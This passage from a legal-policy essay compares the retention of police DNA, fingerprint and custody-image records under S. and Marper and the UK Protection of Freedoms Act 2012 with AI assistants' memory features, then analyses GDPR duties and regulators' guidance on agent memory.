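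These rulings give less support to keeping the records of unconvicted people. Both schemes that the courts upheld involved people with convictions, and the Czech government told the court that its police had to erase a suspect's DNA profile once the suspicion ended, unless the suspect faced other proceedings or had earlier offences. In *S. and Marper* the Strasbourg court had treated limited storage periods as a core principle of data protection. The safest reading is that police should decide to delete a person's record after an acquittal or a dropped case, and use regular review for people they still have a specific reason to record.

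*Judgment of the Court in Case C-371/24* (2026) describes a man whom Paris police detained over a demonstration. He refused to be fingerprinted or photographed, and a court fined him €300 for refusing, although it acquitted him of the offence behind the request. In March 2026 the Court of Justice held that police may not systematically collect biometric data from every suspect, and that they must give clear reasons, even if brief, for each decision. The ruling doesn't set a retention period, but it should make later reviews easier, because a reviewer can compare the recorded reason with the current situation.

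### The American approach

In *Maryland v. King* (2013), the United States Supreme Court considered only whether police could take and analyse an arrested man's DNA in the first place. Police arrested Alonzo King for assault in 2009 and swabbed his cheek, and his DNA profile matched evidence from an unsolved 2003 rape. King argued that the swab was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. The justices held, by five votes to four, that police may take and analyse a cheek swab when they lawfully arrest someone for a serious offence. The majority compared the swab to fingerprinting and photographing, and weighed the state's interest in identifying people in custody against the intrusion of a brief, painless procedure. In dissent, Justice Scalia argued that the police already knew who King was and wanted his DNA to solve other crimes.

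Maryland's law already required the state to destroy the sample if the person was not convicted, so the justices did not have to decide how long police may keep an acquitted person's DNA. The practical difference from Europe is clearer with fingerprints, which Peterson notes American police routinely keep after an arrest, whether or not a conviction followed. A test that focuses on the search also does little for someone who gave the information willingly and objects only to its still being stored years later. Users of AI assistants are usually in that position, so the European cases are the more useful precedent here.

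### A checklist from the cases

No single factor decided every case. Someone reviewing a retention rule can ask:

- What does the record reveal, and what could better software get out of it later? Cell samples and searchable photographs raised more concern than their immediate use suggested.
- Why did the holder collect it, and has that reason ended? An acquittal or a dropped case called for a fresh decision.
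- Does the rule distinguish between serious and minor matters, and between adults and children?
- Does the holder need this person's record, or is it relying on the general usefulness of a large collection?
- Is there an end date, or a regular review that really leads to deletion? An end date 40 years away did not save the French scheme.
- Can the person ask for removal under published criteria, and get a decision that somebody independent can check?
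- Does keeping the record treat someone as a suspect after the suspicion has gone?
- Do comparable record-holders manage with less? The British government found it hard to explain why it needed powers that Scotland did without.

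## How the United Kingdom turned the test into time limits

After *S. and Marper*, the British government could no longer keep every suspect's DNA and fingerprints forever, but the judgment didn't specify how many years would be acceptable. Ministers first proposed six or twelve years, depending on the offence, then six years for almost any unconvicted adult, and finally three years for a much smaller group. Parliament passed the last scheme in the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, and it took effect in England and Wales in October 2013.

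### The schedule in the 2012 Act

When an investigation ends without a charge, or a case without a conviction, the police must destroy the person's fingerprints and DNA profile unless one of the Act's exceptions applies. They may search the national databases first, so an arrest can still connect someone to an old crime.

The exceptions depend mainly on the offence. The official commentary on the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012* (2012) explains that a "qualifying offence" is one on a statutory list that broadly covers serious violent, sexual and terrorist offences. An annex to the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 Explanatory Notes* (2012) compares the new periods with the old ones, with Scotland's, and with those in the Crime and Security Act 2010, which never took effect. For people with no previous convictions, the periods were:

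| Record | Old rule | 2010 Act | Scotland in 2012 | 2012 Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, minor offence, no conviction | Indefinite | 6 years | None | None |
| Adult, charged with a serious offence | Indefinite | 6 years | 3 years, plus possible two-year extensions by a court | 3 years, plus one possible two-year extension by a court |
| Adult, arrested for a serious offence but not charged | Indefinite | 6 years | None | Same as after a charge, but only with the Commissioner's consent |
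| Under 18, no conviction | Indefinite | 3 years | As for adults | As for adults |
| Penalty notice for disorder (an on-the-spot fine) | Indefinite | 6 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| DNA sample | Indefinite | Up to 6 months | Same as the profile | Up to 6 months |

Suppose a jury acquits a man of robbery and he has no previous convictions. The police may keep his DNA profile and fingerprints for three years. During the last three months of that period, they may ask a District Judge to extend it by two years, to a maximum of five. Whichever side loses can appeal to the Crown Court. If the police had arrested him for the robbery but never charged him, they would have needed an independent Commissioner's consent to keep the records. If they had arrested him for a minor theft instead, they would have had to destroy the records when the case ended.

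He would lose this protection if he had an earlier conviction for a recordable offence. The police could then keep the records from the new arrest indefinitely, even though the jury acquitted him. The Act makes an exception for people whose only conviction is for a minor offence they committed as a child, unless they received a sentence of five years or more for it.

DNA samples have the shortest limit. The police must destroy a sample once a laboratory has made a profile from it, and in any case within six months, unless they need it for a court case. The Home Office, the interior ministry, had proposed this rule in *Keeping the Right People on the DNA Database* (2009), the government's response to the Strasbourg judgment. At the time, laboratories held samples from more than 4.5 million people, partly in case the police adopted a better profiling method and had to analyse everyone again.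 The Home Office now thought this very unlikely. If anyone disputed a match, the police would have to arrest the suspect anyway and could take a new sample then. The proposal also covered convicted people, which the judgment did not require.

### Where the six years came from

The 2009 paper proposed keeping the DNA profiles of most unconvicted people for six years, or twelve if the suspected offence was violent, sexual or related to terrorism. To justify these limits, the Home Office asked how long after an arrest it takes for someone's risk of rearrest to fall to the general population's risk of arrest. Once it has, the police have no more reason to keep that person's profile than anyone else's.

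Two American studies suggested that the risk after an arrest takes a long time to fall to the general level. Among people born in Philadelphia in 1958, those who had been arrested still had a noticeably higher risk after five years. For people first arrested in New York in 1980, the risk took 14 years to reach the general level if they were 18 and the offence was robbery, and more than 13 years if they were 16 and it was burglary.

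The Home Office tried to repeat this work with British data, but could only use records of convictions. It took people convicted in 2001, counted their reconvictions over the next six years and extrapolated. After about four years, their risk had fallen to that of males aged 16 to 20, the group that offends most, and it would take 14 or 15 years to fall to that of the general population. The data could support a limit of four years or fifteen, depending on the comparison group. The Home Office described its choice of six years as a "value judgment".

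These were also the wrong people, since the new rule was for people without convictions. The Home Office admitted that its method worked only if both groups had a similar risk of offending, and that this claim was controversial. Its main evidence for the claim was a sample of 532 cases from the Jill Dando Institute, a crime research centre in London. Of the people against whom the police had taken no further action, 40% were arrested again during the follow-up period, compared with 46% of those who had received a caution and 35% of those given a non-custodial sentence.

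This is weak evidence for a six-year rule. The researchers followed people for 30 to 54 months, so the sample can't show what happens in the fifth or sixth year. The group with the longest follow-up had only 99 people, divided among three outcomes. A second arrest also doesn't prove that someone committed an offence, and the police may be quicker to arrest a person they already know. The Home Office acknowledged that some of the new research had not yet been through full peer review.

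The case for retention depends on how often an old profile helps to solve a crime that the police would not otherwise have solved. Even good evidence about rearrest would show only part of this, because many offences leave no useful DNA, and the police can take a new sample when they arrest someone again.

The twelve-year period had even less evidence behind it. The Home Office called the evidence on serious reoffending unclear and relied on common sense, arguing that a missed detection would do more harm. By its own figures, 52% of reoffending happens within six years and two-thirds within twelve, so doubling the period from six years to twelve would cover only about another 15%.

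The government then dropped the twelve-year tier. The 2010 Act set a retention limit of six years for unconvicted adults, whatever the suspected offence, and three years for children. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the six-year period disproportionate and potentially arbitrary, and thought the government had discounted the stigma for innocent people. Parliament passed the Act anyway, but a new government came to power in May 2010 and never brought these provisions into force.

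The new government took most of its scheme from Scotland, whose rules the Strasbourg court had already cited with approval. This made three years legally safer than six, but the choice wasn't based on better research on reoffending. The Joint Committee welcomed the change but said it could not confirm that the new periods were proportionate without fuller statistics on the DNA database.

England and Wales departed from Scotland's rules in two ways. Their police can keep records after an arrest alone if the Commissioner consents, which Scottish police could not do. Scottish courts could also extend the three-year limit more than once, which English and Welsh courts cannot do. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner and the Scottish Government have since presented a joint review of Scotland's retention laws, according to the Scottish Commissioner's *Newsletter No.13 December 2025* (2025).

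### Whether the Act is proportionate

Joe Purshouse, a criminal law lecturer, makes the strongest academic criticism of the Act in *Article 8 and the Retention of Non-Conviction DNA and Fingerprint Data*. He calls the Act precautionary rather than proportionate, meaning that the police keep a record because the person might offend in the future, without having to show that this particular person is likely to.

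British courts divide proportionality into four questions. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right? Is the measure rationally connected to that aim? Could a less intrusive measure have achieved it? Does the benefit outweigh the harm to the people affected? Purshouse accepts that preventing crime is important enough, but thinks the Act fails on the other three.

The rational connection depends on the Act's assumption that someone suspected of a serious offence is more likely than other unconvicted people to commit a crime that DNA could solve. Purshouse finds no good evidence for this. Several studies suggest that the offence someone is first arrested for is a poor predictor of their later offending. The database's published statistics couldn't be used to test the assumption either, because they counted the crimes the database helped to solve without separating matches to convicted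 people from matches to unconvicted people.

Purshouse suggests a less intrusive measure that considers how likely it is that the person committed the offence. The Act lets the police keep the profiles of two defendants who faced the same serious charge for three years, even if one has a confirmed alibi and the other escaped conviction on a procedural error despite overwhelming evidence. Purshouse would have senior officers decide case by case, as they already do when an employer vets someone for work with children and the police hold an unproven allegation against that person. The vetting system handles three to four million applications a year, of which 1.1 to 1.2 million match local police records. There were only about 869,000 arrests in the year to spring 2016, so Purshouse doubts that the extra work would be prohibitive.

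Individual decisions would help the person with the alibi, but they would also require the police to sort acquitted people by how guilty they still seem, which could make the stigma worse. Under a fixed period, keeping a profile implies only that the person was charged. Purshouse's criticism also applies less to people whom the police arrested but never charged, since the Act already requires an individual decision for them.

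The police justify retention by pointing to the crimes that old profiles have helped to solve. The Home Office estimated that between May 2001 and the end of 2005 the database held about 200,000 profiles that the police would have had to remove under the earlier law. About 8,500 of these were linked to crime scenes, involving nearly 14,000 offences, including 114 murders and 116 rapes. This is a serious benefit, although about 96% of the profiles produced no link.

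One of the Home Office's examples is Kensley Larrier, whom police arrested in May 2002 for possessing an offensive weapon. The case ended that October without a conviction, but police kept his DNA profile. It matched DNA from a rape in July 2004, and a court later jailed him for five years. The rape came 26 months after the arrest, so a three-year limit would have been long enough. But the 2012 Act allows three years only for the serious offences it lists, and possessing an offensive weapon may not be one of them.

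The Home Office used this kind of case to argue against Scotland's approach. Arrests for drug offences were the most common source of the old profiles that matched murder cases. Purshouse relies on similar research to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. If the first offence is a poor guide to later ones, the police could reasonably keep everyone's profile or hardly anyone's, but the line between serious and minor offences is hard to defend. Under Article 8 the state has to justify the interference, so the lack of evidence favours Purshouse on the legal question.

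### The Commissioner's decisions

If the police arrest someone for a serious offence but do not charge them, they can apply to keep the person's records if the alleged victim was under 18, a vulnerable adult or in a close relationship with the suspect. In other cases they must argue that they need the records to prevent or detect crime. They must notify the person, who has 28 days to object.

*Biometrics Commissioner's valedictory report* (Whitelaw, 2026), published in May, gives the latest figures. Francesca Whitelaw was interim Commissioner from July to October 2025. Police forces made 288 applications between January 2024 and March 2025, and London's Metropolitan Police made 163 of them. Forces made 221 applications in 2024, up from 195 in 2023.

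The police rarely use this exception. In 2016 they made 136 applications, roughly one for every 6,400 arrests at the rate Purshouse reports. Most of those arrests were ineligible because they were for minor offences or led to a charge. Still, many forces hardly ever apply. West Midlands Police, one of the largest in England, made its first applications during Whitelaw's reporting period, more than ten years after the rules took effect. Having to prepare a case for each person probably limits retention as much as the Commissioner's refusals do.

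Refusals have become rare as well. From 2014 to 2016, commissioners refused 28% of the applications they decided. For applications from 2022 to 2024, they had refused fewer than 4%, with 107 still undecided. The police may have learned which cases succeed, since the Commissioner's office runs workshops and sends them advice every quarter. Commissioners may also have become less strict, but the report doesn't give enough detail about the cases to tell.

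Few people object to an application. The report's text gives nine objections for the 15 months, but its table gives 16, which fits the 6% rate given in both. Whitelaw considers the low number a concern. Some people may not understand the notice, and about a fifth of the applications concern children. An "appropriate adult" should support the child, but at least one force tells this adult only that it has made an application, without explaining the allegations. Many people also worried that employers would find out. Whitelaw obtained confirmation that criminal record checks never show that the police have kept someone's biometrics, although they may show the allegation.

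### What happens when nobody decides in time

National security cases follow a different procedure, in which a chief officer can make a "national security determination" to keep someone's biometric records for up to five years at a time. The Commissioner reviews each determination afterwards. Chief officers made 651 determinations between January 2024 and March 2025 and declined to make 35. They often choose only one year. At the end of 2024/25, police counter-terrorism databases held records on 14,505 people, a fifth of whom had no conviction. Records kept under these determinations produced 220 matches in 2024, though Whitelaw doesn't report how many helped an investigation.

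The review procedure stopped working in August 2024, when the previous Commissioner left. The government had planned to abolish the post, but the bill to do so failed when Parliament was dissolved for an election. The post stayed empty until Whitelaw arrived on 1 July 2025, when about 550 determinations were waiting for review. Whitelaw reviewed 136 of them by 30 October, but the backlog grew to 677 because chief officers kept making new determinations.

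The police could lawfully keep the records while they waited. Some of the people affected should probably not have been on file, since Whitelaw ordered deletion in four of the 136 cases and challenged another 17. If the same proportion held for the whole backlog, the Commissioner would have told the police to destroy about 20 people's records. This is only a rough estimate, because Whitelaw gave priority to determinations that had been close to expiry.

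The delay also meant that the police might have lost the records of people they still considered dangerous. Their computer system automatically marks records for destruction when a determination expires, and counter-terrorism officers found some determinations that would expire before the Commissioner could review them, and therefore before a chief officer could consider renewing them. Officials solved this by sending the cases back to the chief officers, who could decide again whether the police needed the records. Whitelaw nevertheless thinks it was right that the system destroyed records at expiry, as the law requires.

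The police lost biometric records in 26 cases during the 15 months. They classed three as high risk and ten as low risk, and were still reviewing the other 13. In some cases staff missed the deadline. In others they misread the law and kept records from terrorism arrests for three years and four months, by which time the records had expired. A software fault caused further losses. When the police shortened the period of a determination after a challenge from the Commissioner's office, the system had different dates for review and destruction, so the records expired before anyone reviewed them. A recent upgrade should prevent this.

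### The photographs the Act left out

The 2012 Act set no time limits for the photographs that police take on arrest. That year, the High Court ruled in *RMC and FJ* that the Metropolitan Police's policy of keeping unconvicted people's photographs was unlawful. According to Computer Weekly's *UK police continue to hold millions of custody images unlawfully*, the two main reasons were that the police treated unconvicted people the same as convicted ones and that the six-year retention period was disproportionate.

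The government ordered a review, the Home Office's *Custody Image Review*, which took until 2017 and led to a right for unconvicted people to ask for their photographs to be deleted. The Home Office recommended that chief officers normally agree unless they had a policing purpose and an exceptional reason to keep the picture, or a highly exceptional reason if the person had been under 18. It also recommended that the police review photographs automatically after set periods. In practice, an unconvicted person usually has to ask for a photograph to be removed, whereas the police have to act if they want to keep DNA or fingerprints.

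In May 2018, a committee of MPs called the lack of automatic deletion unacceptable because people may not know that they can apply to have their images deleted, Police Professional reported in *Lack of automatic custody image deletion ‘unacceptable’*. Lancashire Police's *Custody image deletion guidance* tells people with several arrests to make a separate request for each set of pictures. Liberty Investigates' *Police are unlawfully storing personal data of suspects after they’re cleared* reported that 11 of 17 inspected forces reviewed and deleted photographs only when someone asked.

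The technical problem is partly that the photographs are filed by contact with the police, not by conviction status, so a computer can't select those of unconvicted people. Forces also upload the pictures from their own systems to the Police National Database, so deleting the national copy leaves the local one in place, and other forces may have more pictures of the same person. In February 2023, Fraser Sampson, then the Biometrics Commissioner, told a parliamentary committee that the Home Office had given the national database's lack of a bulk deletion function as another reason.

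The police had faced a similar problem with DNA. In 2009, according to the Home Office, about 500,000 of the 850,000 profiles that might belong to unconvicted people had no linked record on the Police National Computer, so police couldn't use it to check whether those people had convictions. A retention rule that depends on the outcome of a case can't run automatically unless someone has recorded that outcome with the data.

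Officials hoped that a new police computer system would solve the problem for photographs. According to the *Custody Image Part 1 Discussion Paper* (2020), its designers could link each picture to the person's conviction status, but the police would first have to move the entire collection into it. Officials did not expect the move to happen soon. The *Custody Image Part 3 Update* (2020), prepared for a May 2019 meeting, described 2023 as "significantly in the future" and proposed that forces delete pictures by hand in the meantime, locally and nationally.

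The plan did not clear the backlog. Sampson estimated in 2023 that the national database probably contained several million unlawfully held photographs. In 2022, a senior police officer had warned other chief constables about the potentially unlawful retention of 19 million images. That is roughly the size of the whole national collection in 2016, so it probably includes many pictures that the police could lawfully keep. Nobody seems to have an exact count, perhaps because the files don't show who was convicted.

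The National Police Chiefs' Council defends the collection as one of the most valuable sources of intelligence for frontline officers and investigators. It accepts that the police need better control of the collection, and started a national programme with the Home Office in October 2023. But the Commissioner's next annual report, covering the year to March 2024, found that forces were still keeping photographs of people they had arrested but never charged, and using them, possibly for facial recognition.

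In 2026, photographs still had no statutory time limit. *Police Custody* (Jones, 2026), a Home Office minister's written answer to Parliament in April, says the police follow a code of practice and guidance under which they should keep images only where necessary and proportionate. People can apply for deletion, as before. In November, police inspectors found that the police had kept photographs they should have deleted, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of a report in the Guardian.

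People can go to court if the police refuse to delete a record about them. *The limits of police record retention* (Administrative Court Blog, 2026) describes a boy with autism who, aged eight, allegedly stamped on a riding stable employee's foot and made threats. His mother said he was having an autistic meltdown. Warwickshire Police refused to delete the written record of the allegation. In September 2026, the High Court held that the force had misapplied its guidance, breached Article 8 and discriminated against the boy because of his disability. However, the ruling came almost three years after the incident and applied to a single record.

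The government plans to replace the guidance with legislation. In the April answer, the minister promised a legal framework that would include rules on biometric retention. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, confirmed plans to legislate and create a single independent oversight body. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says this body could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules from using facial recognition.

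The current Commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the plan but wanted to know how the law will define necessity and proportionality, and whether the new body will have enough resources. The government had not yet presented the bill to Parliament when the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, 2026) appeared on 17 November.

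## Applying the test to a private company

The woman who asked ChatGPT for help with her shifts told OpenAI about her epilepsy voluntarily. She got the help she wanted, and she can delete the chat whenever she likes. The police took Michael Marper's fingerprints after arresting him, did so for their own purposes, and did not let him delete them at will. Anyone who judges assistant memory by the police cases has to show that the comparison holds despite these differences.

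The comparison with police records seems to be new. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, liken an AI agent to a long-serving executive assistant who knows their employer's favourite plane seat and social security number. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, contrast an AI agent with a human partner, who would gradually forget. Frazier and Joseph worry that an agent's memory could become "a permanent surveillance file", but they don't discuss the law on police files.

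### Objections to the comparison

Police take fingerprints whether or not the suspect agrees, and a French court fined one man €300 for refusing, whereas a ChatGPT user can choose not to mention an illness. That difference concerns how a record is obtained, but the judges in *S. and Marper* objected to how long the police kept it. The woman with epilepsy chose to have an email written, which doesn't mean she chose to have a note kept about her. If the sample that Dash and colleagues studied is typical, users didn't ask for about 96% of the memories ChatGPT saves.

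The objection does hold for the few memories that users asked the assistant to keep. If she had typed "remember that I have epilepsy", she would have chosen to have the fact stored as well as to disclose it, and a rule that deleted it against her wishes would need a good reason.

Dorri and Zwick argue that even when users disclose information willingly, an imbalance remains, because the company can recall and combine the whole history of the relationship and the user can't. In one of their examples, a customer disputes a refused loan and the company quotes old conversations that the customer has no record of. Their paper is theoretical, so it can't show how often this happens. Chat users can reread their own transcripts, which reduces the imbalance, but they can't see everything the software has derived from them.

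Another objection is that Article 8 binds states, so the woman could not bring a case against OpenAI before the European Court of Human Rights. She could, however, bring one against her own government if its law left her unprotected. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a private employer had monitored a worker's messages and dismissed him, and the court found a violation because the Romanian courts had not properly protected his privacy. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) also connect Article 8 to companies through Convention 108+, the updated version of the organisation's data protection treaty. They apply the treaty's principles, including proportionality, to technology providers as well as public authorities.

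This only partly answers the objection. A state has to show that it keeps a record for one of the aims listed in Article 8 and that doing so meets a pressing social need. A company may keep data for any lawful business purpose if it meets the conditions in data protection law. Saying that an assistant's retention rule fails the *S. and Marper* test is therefore an analogy. To show that the rule is illegal, a critic has to show that it breaches legislation that binds the company.

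The biggest real difference is who benefits. The public gained from the police keeping S.'s DNA profile, while S. bore the burden. With assistant memory, the user gets much of the benefit. Frazier and Joseph imagine someone who tells an agent to forget a peanut allergy and months later asks it to order lunch. The agent orders a spring roll with peanut sauce, and the person ends up in hospital. A retention schedule that deleted allergies after a year could cause the same harm.

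However, this is an argument for keeping the allergy, not the rest of the file. The company benefits too, since it may train models on the data, and people are less likely to leave an assistant that knows them well. Memory can also work against the user. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) describes someone with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. A system might wrongly conclude that the user is no longer allergic. In another of Frazier and Joseph's examples, an agent notices that someone goes to the pub after long meetings and starts reserving them a table, although they are trying to drink less.

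The user gets the benefit of an assistant's memory and bears most of the risk, so the user's wishes should count for far more than a suspect's wishes about a police database. This is a good reason to let people extend a retention period, but a weaker one for a company to keep notes forever about people it never asked.

Finally, a user can leave, whereas a person can't withdraw from a police database. But closing the app deletes nothing, and the user loses years of context by leaving. Frazier and Joseph compare this loss to having to get a new number when changing phone companies, as customers once did. Import tools like Anthropic's and Google's have since made switching easier, but a new assistant may interpret the same note differently. Frazier and Joseph suggest that one agent's note that a user prefers emails that get to the point could become "ignores email niceties" in another.

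Still, users have much more control than S. and Marper had. They can delete visible memories in a minute, whereas S. and Marper had to persuade a chief constable that their case was exceptional. Users have the least control over derived memories, which they may not know about.

### Where the comparison fits best

None of these objections applies to the records an assistant keeps about people other than its user. One example is the friend whose dietary restriction Meta's Muse remembers before a dinner party. The friend did not choose to tell Meta, may not know that Meta has the information, gets little from it beyond a suitable dinner, and has no account to close. The friend's position is much like that of someone whose records the police kept after dropping the case, and arguably worse, because a suspect at least knows that the police took a swab. Other people can also affect what an agent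 stores about its user. Frazier and Joseph suggest that a colleague or spouse might add entries without the user's knowledge, or that the agent might draw wrong conclusions from the user's conversations with others.

The content of the records also supports the comparison. An assistant's notes are more revealing than fingerprints, since anyone can read a note about epilepsy but not a fingerprint. However, the company usually does less with its records than the police do. An assistant normally searches one user's memory to answer that user, while police search their databases to find suspects among millions of people.

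That could change, as it did for old police photographs once software could search them. Frazier and Joseph also point out that the longer memories last, the more likely someone is to misuse, subpoena or steal them.

Most of the questions from the police cases therefore still apply, though some need adjusting:

| Question from the police cases | Does it apply to assistant memory? |
|---|---|
| What does the record reveal, now and with better software? | Yes. Anyone can read the notes, and assistants keep getting new ways to use old chats |
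| Has the reason for collecting it ended? | Yes, for notes left over from a finished task. It is harder to answer for notes the user asked for |
| How serious was the suspected offence? | No. The sensitivity of the information is a reasonable substitute |
| Is the person a child? | Yes |
| Does the holder need this record, or just a large collection? | Yes, especially for model training. Personalisation does depend on the individual record |
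| Is there an end date or a real review? | Yes |
| Can the person get it removed, with an independent check? | Yes. Removal is easy for visible memory and hard for hidden memory |
| Does it treat the person as a suspect? | Mostly no |
| Do comparable holders manage with less? | Yes. Anthropic keeps health out of Claude's memory by default, and Google gives Gemini chats an 18-month limit |

### One health detail under the GDPR

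Companies that serve people in the European Union have binding duties under the GDPR, whether or not the police comparison holds. The United Kingdom has a very similar law. Loomba and Leong explain that these duties fit assistant memory fairly easily because the software saves it in identifiable, searchable storage, much like an ordinary customer database.

If ChatGPT has saved the note "Has epilepsy and wants day shifts", OpenAI needs a legal basis under the GDPR for keeping it. Of the six available, only contract, consent and legitimate interests are realistic for memory.

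A company can rely on contract if it needs the data to provide the service the user signed up for. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this strictly, requiring the company to show that it could not deliver the main object of the contract without using the data. ChatGPT can write an email without storing it afterwards, and it still works with memory turned off, so contract looks like a weak basis for keeping memories in a general chat service. It would be stronger for a personal agent that people buy because it learns about them.

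If a company relies on consent, the user must agree through a clear action, and leaving on a setting that the company switched on doesn't count. So it matters whether Google turned on Gemini's memory by default in the UK while relying on consent for it. The user can withdraw consent at any time, and the company must then delete the data unless it has another legal basis for keeping it.

Legitimate interests is the most flexible basis. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from the Spanish data protection regulator (AEPD), sets out the test. The company must clearly identify its interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and check that the person's interests and rights don't outweigh it. This is close to the proportionality test that courts applied to the police. The user can object, and the company must then stop processing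 the data unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

Any of these might be enough for "wants day shifts", but not for "has epilepsy", because the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless a specific exception also applies. Contract and legitimate interests are not among the exceptions, and explicit consent is the only one that seems likely to fit a consumer chat service. Typing the diagnosis into a chat may amount to explicit consent to use it for that email, although this is debatable. It is hard to see how it could be explicit consent to keep a separate note for years.

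If she never gave that consent, the company should not have saved the diagnosis, so it has no retention period to work out. Anthropic's default of leaving health out of Claude's memory comes closest to meeting this requirement.

The problem is worse if the note is about someone else, such as a friend who has epilepsy. The user can't give explicit consent on the friend's behalf, and none of the other exceptions obviously applies. The GDPR exempts people who handle personal data for purely private purposes, so the user may keep such a note in a diary, but that exemption doesn't cover the company that provides the diary.

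Now suppose the woman did give explicit consent to a memory of her health. The company still has to follow the GDPR's other rules.

Purpose limitation means that a company must collect data for a specific, stated purpose and not reuse the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. She gave the diagnosis to get an email written. If the company had also told her clearly that it would use health details to personalise later answers, it could use the note when she asks about sleep, but that purpose would not cover choosing advertisements. A purpose as broad as "improving your experience" would make this rule almost useless, because nearly any later use would fit.

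Data minimisation limits the company to the data it needs for the purpose. The note could have said "wants day shifts" and left out the reason. In a similar example from the AEPD, an agent checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one person.

Storage limitation means the company may keep the data in identifiable form only for as long as it needs to for the purpose. The GDPR sets no fixed period. The AEPD notes that when an organisation introduces an agent, it must tell people about any change in how long it will keep their data, or at least how it will decide the period. "Until you delete it" is clear enough, but it makes the user responsible for noticing that the purpose has ended.

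In 2024, in a case that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta, the Court of Justice held that a social network may not use all the personal data it has for targeted advertising without any time limit and without distinguishing between types of data. The Strasbourg judges had very similar objections to the British DNA database, and the Meta ruling is probably the best legal support for applying their reasoning to companies. An AI company could answer that the ruling was about advertising, whereas memory helps the user. That might justify a longer retention period, but it doesn't explain why the company should keep a user's diagnosis and favourite bird for the same length of time.

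The GDPR also requires data protection by default. The company's standard settings must limit processing to what each purpose needs, and the rule expressly covers how long data is stored. Memory that is on by default and has no end date is difficult to reconcile with this rule. A company would have to argue that indefinite storage is necessary for most users, including those who have never asked the assistant to remember anything.

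Finally, the woman can demand erasure. How easily she succeeds depends on the legal basis:

- If the company relies on her consent, she can withdraw it without giving a reason.
- If it relies on legitimate interests, she can object, and the company must show compelling grounds for keeping the note.
- If it relies on contract, she has to show that the company no longer needs the note for the service, or end the contract.

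Withdrawing her explicit consent should be enough in every case to have the diagnosis itself deleted, since the company would lose its exception for health data. The company normally has one month to respond. It may refuse if it needs the data to comply with a legal obligation or deal with a legal claim, but not because the note might be useful one day. The GDPR also has exceptions for freedom of expression, public health, archiving and research.

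### What regulators have said about memory

Regulators began to discuss agent memory in detail in 2026, and so far they have mostly issued guidance and early opinions. In July 2026, France's AI and Digital Council (CIANum) and its data protection authority (CNIL) published a joint note, *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles*. It distinguishes the context an agent uses during a task, which is deleted when the task ends, from memory that persists between tasks.

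Their main worry about retention is that an agent system can have many memory stores. A central agent may pass work to several specialised ones, each with its own store. A user who deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with the system may find it hard to confirm that every agent has deleted it too. Copies can also become inconsistent, so that one agent has the corrected version of a fact while another still uses the old one.

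CIANum and CNIL suggest giving each agent a separate memory that other agents can't read automatically, and separating memories by task. They also suggest limiting memory size and having entries expire after a certain time or be replaced by newer information. They don't propose a number of days or years, and they acknowledge that their ideas still need testing against new products.

Automatic expiry would be a real change from most current assistants. Replacing old entries with newer ones limits retention less reliably. It works for an address, because people move and mention the new one. It would not remove a record of a chronic illness that nobody updates, and a time limit matters most for entries of that kind.

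The AEPD's February guide has more practical detail, recommending separate retention periods for each category of data and each component of a system. It advises organisations to consider turning persistent memory off for some tasks, or letting users turn it off. The AEPD distinguishes this from telling an agent to ignore what it has stored, which is only suppression. The guide also suggests regularly removing unused entries and stored passwords.

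The AEPD singles out activity logs, which it calls "shadow memory". A language model that serves several parts of an organisation may log the prompts from all of them and so build a profile that no department intended to create. The AEPD recommends that such a model record little more than the source and type of each request. It also asks whether a customer service agent needs personal details from old complaints to handle new ones.

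However, the guide is for organisations that use agents in their own work, and the AEPD expressly excludes private use at home. It would apply more directly to an employer that introduces Copilot than to someone who chats with Gemini privately. Its reasoning about memory would still be useful for consumer products.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) presents its report on agentic AI as early thoughts. It warns that companies may define purposes too broadly in order to allow for open-ended tasks, and that agents may use or infer sensitive data unintentionally. It also lists the concentration of personal information in personal assistants as a risk. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that the ICO had committed to holding workshops and that a statutory code on AI and automated decisions was due in 2026. A code on those subjects may not cover retention in much detail.

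The Council of Europe's draft guidelines are firmer on risk assessments, which can't by themselves make a company's use of data acceptable. If an assessment shows that a practice is incompatible with Convention 108+, the company may have to redesign it or stop. According to the trade publication PPC Land, a revised draft from August 2026 counts memory features as part of the system that companies must assess, so checking the language model alone would not be enough. The guidelines explain existing treaty principles and don't add new obligations.

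CIANum and CNIL expected the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, to publish guidelines by the end of 2026 on how the GDPR fits with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. They also urged the Board to produce recommendations for agents. The AI Act applies to agents but has no special rules for them.

A company writing a retention rule should keep its legal duties separate from these proposals:

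| Subject | Binding under the GDPR | Suggested by regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Keep data no longer than the purpose needs, and tell users the period or how the company decides it | Automatic expiry; separate periods for each component |
| Amount | Keep only what the purpose needs | Size limits; separate memories for each agent or task |
| Default settings | Limit data and storage periods to what each purpose needs | Turn memory off for some high-risk tasks |
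| Health data | Explicit consent or another listed exception | Let users choose which sensitive data an agent can reach |
| Deletion | Erase on a valid request unless an exception applies | Regular clean-ups; checks that different agents' memories agree |

The suggestions can still matter legally, because a company that ignores an inexpensive measure its regulator has recommended will find it harder to argue that it took appropriate steps.

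### The United States

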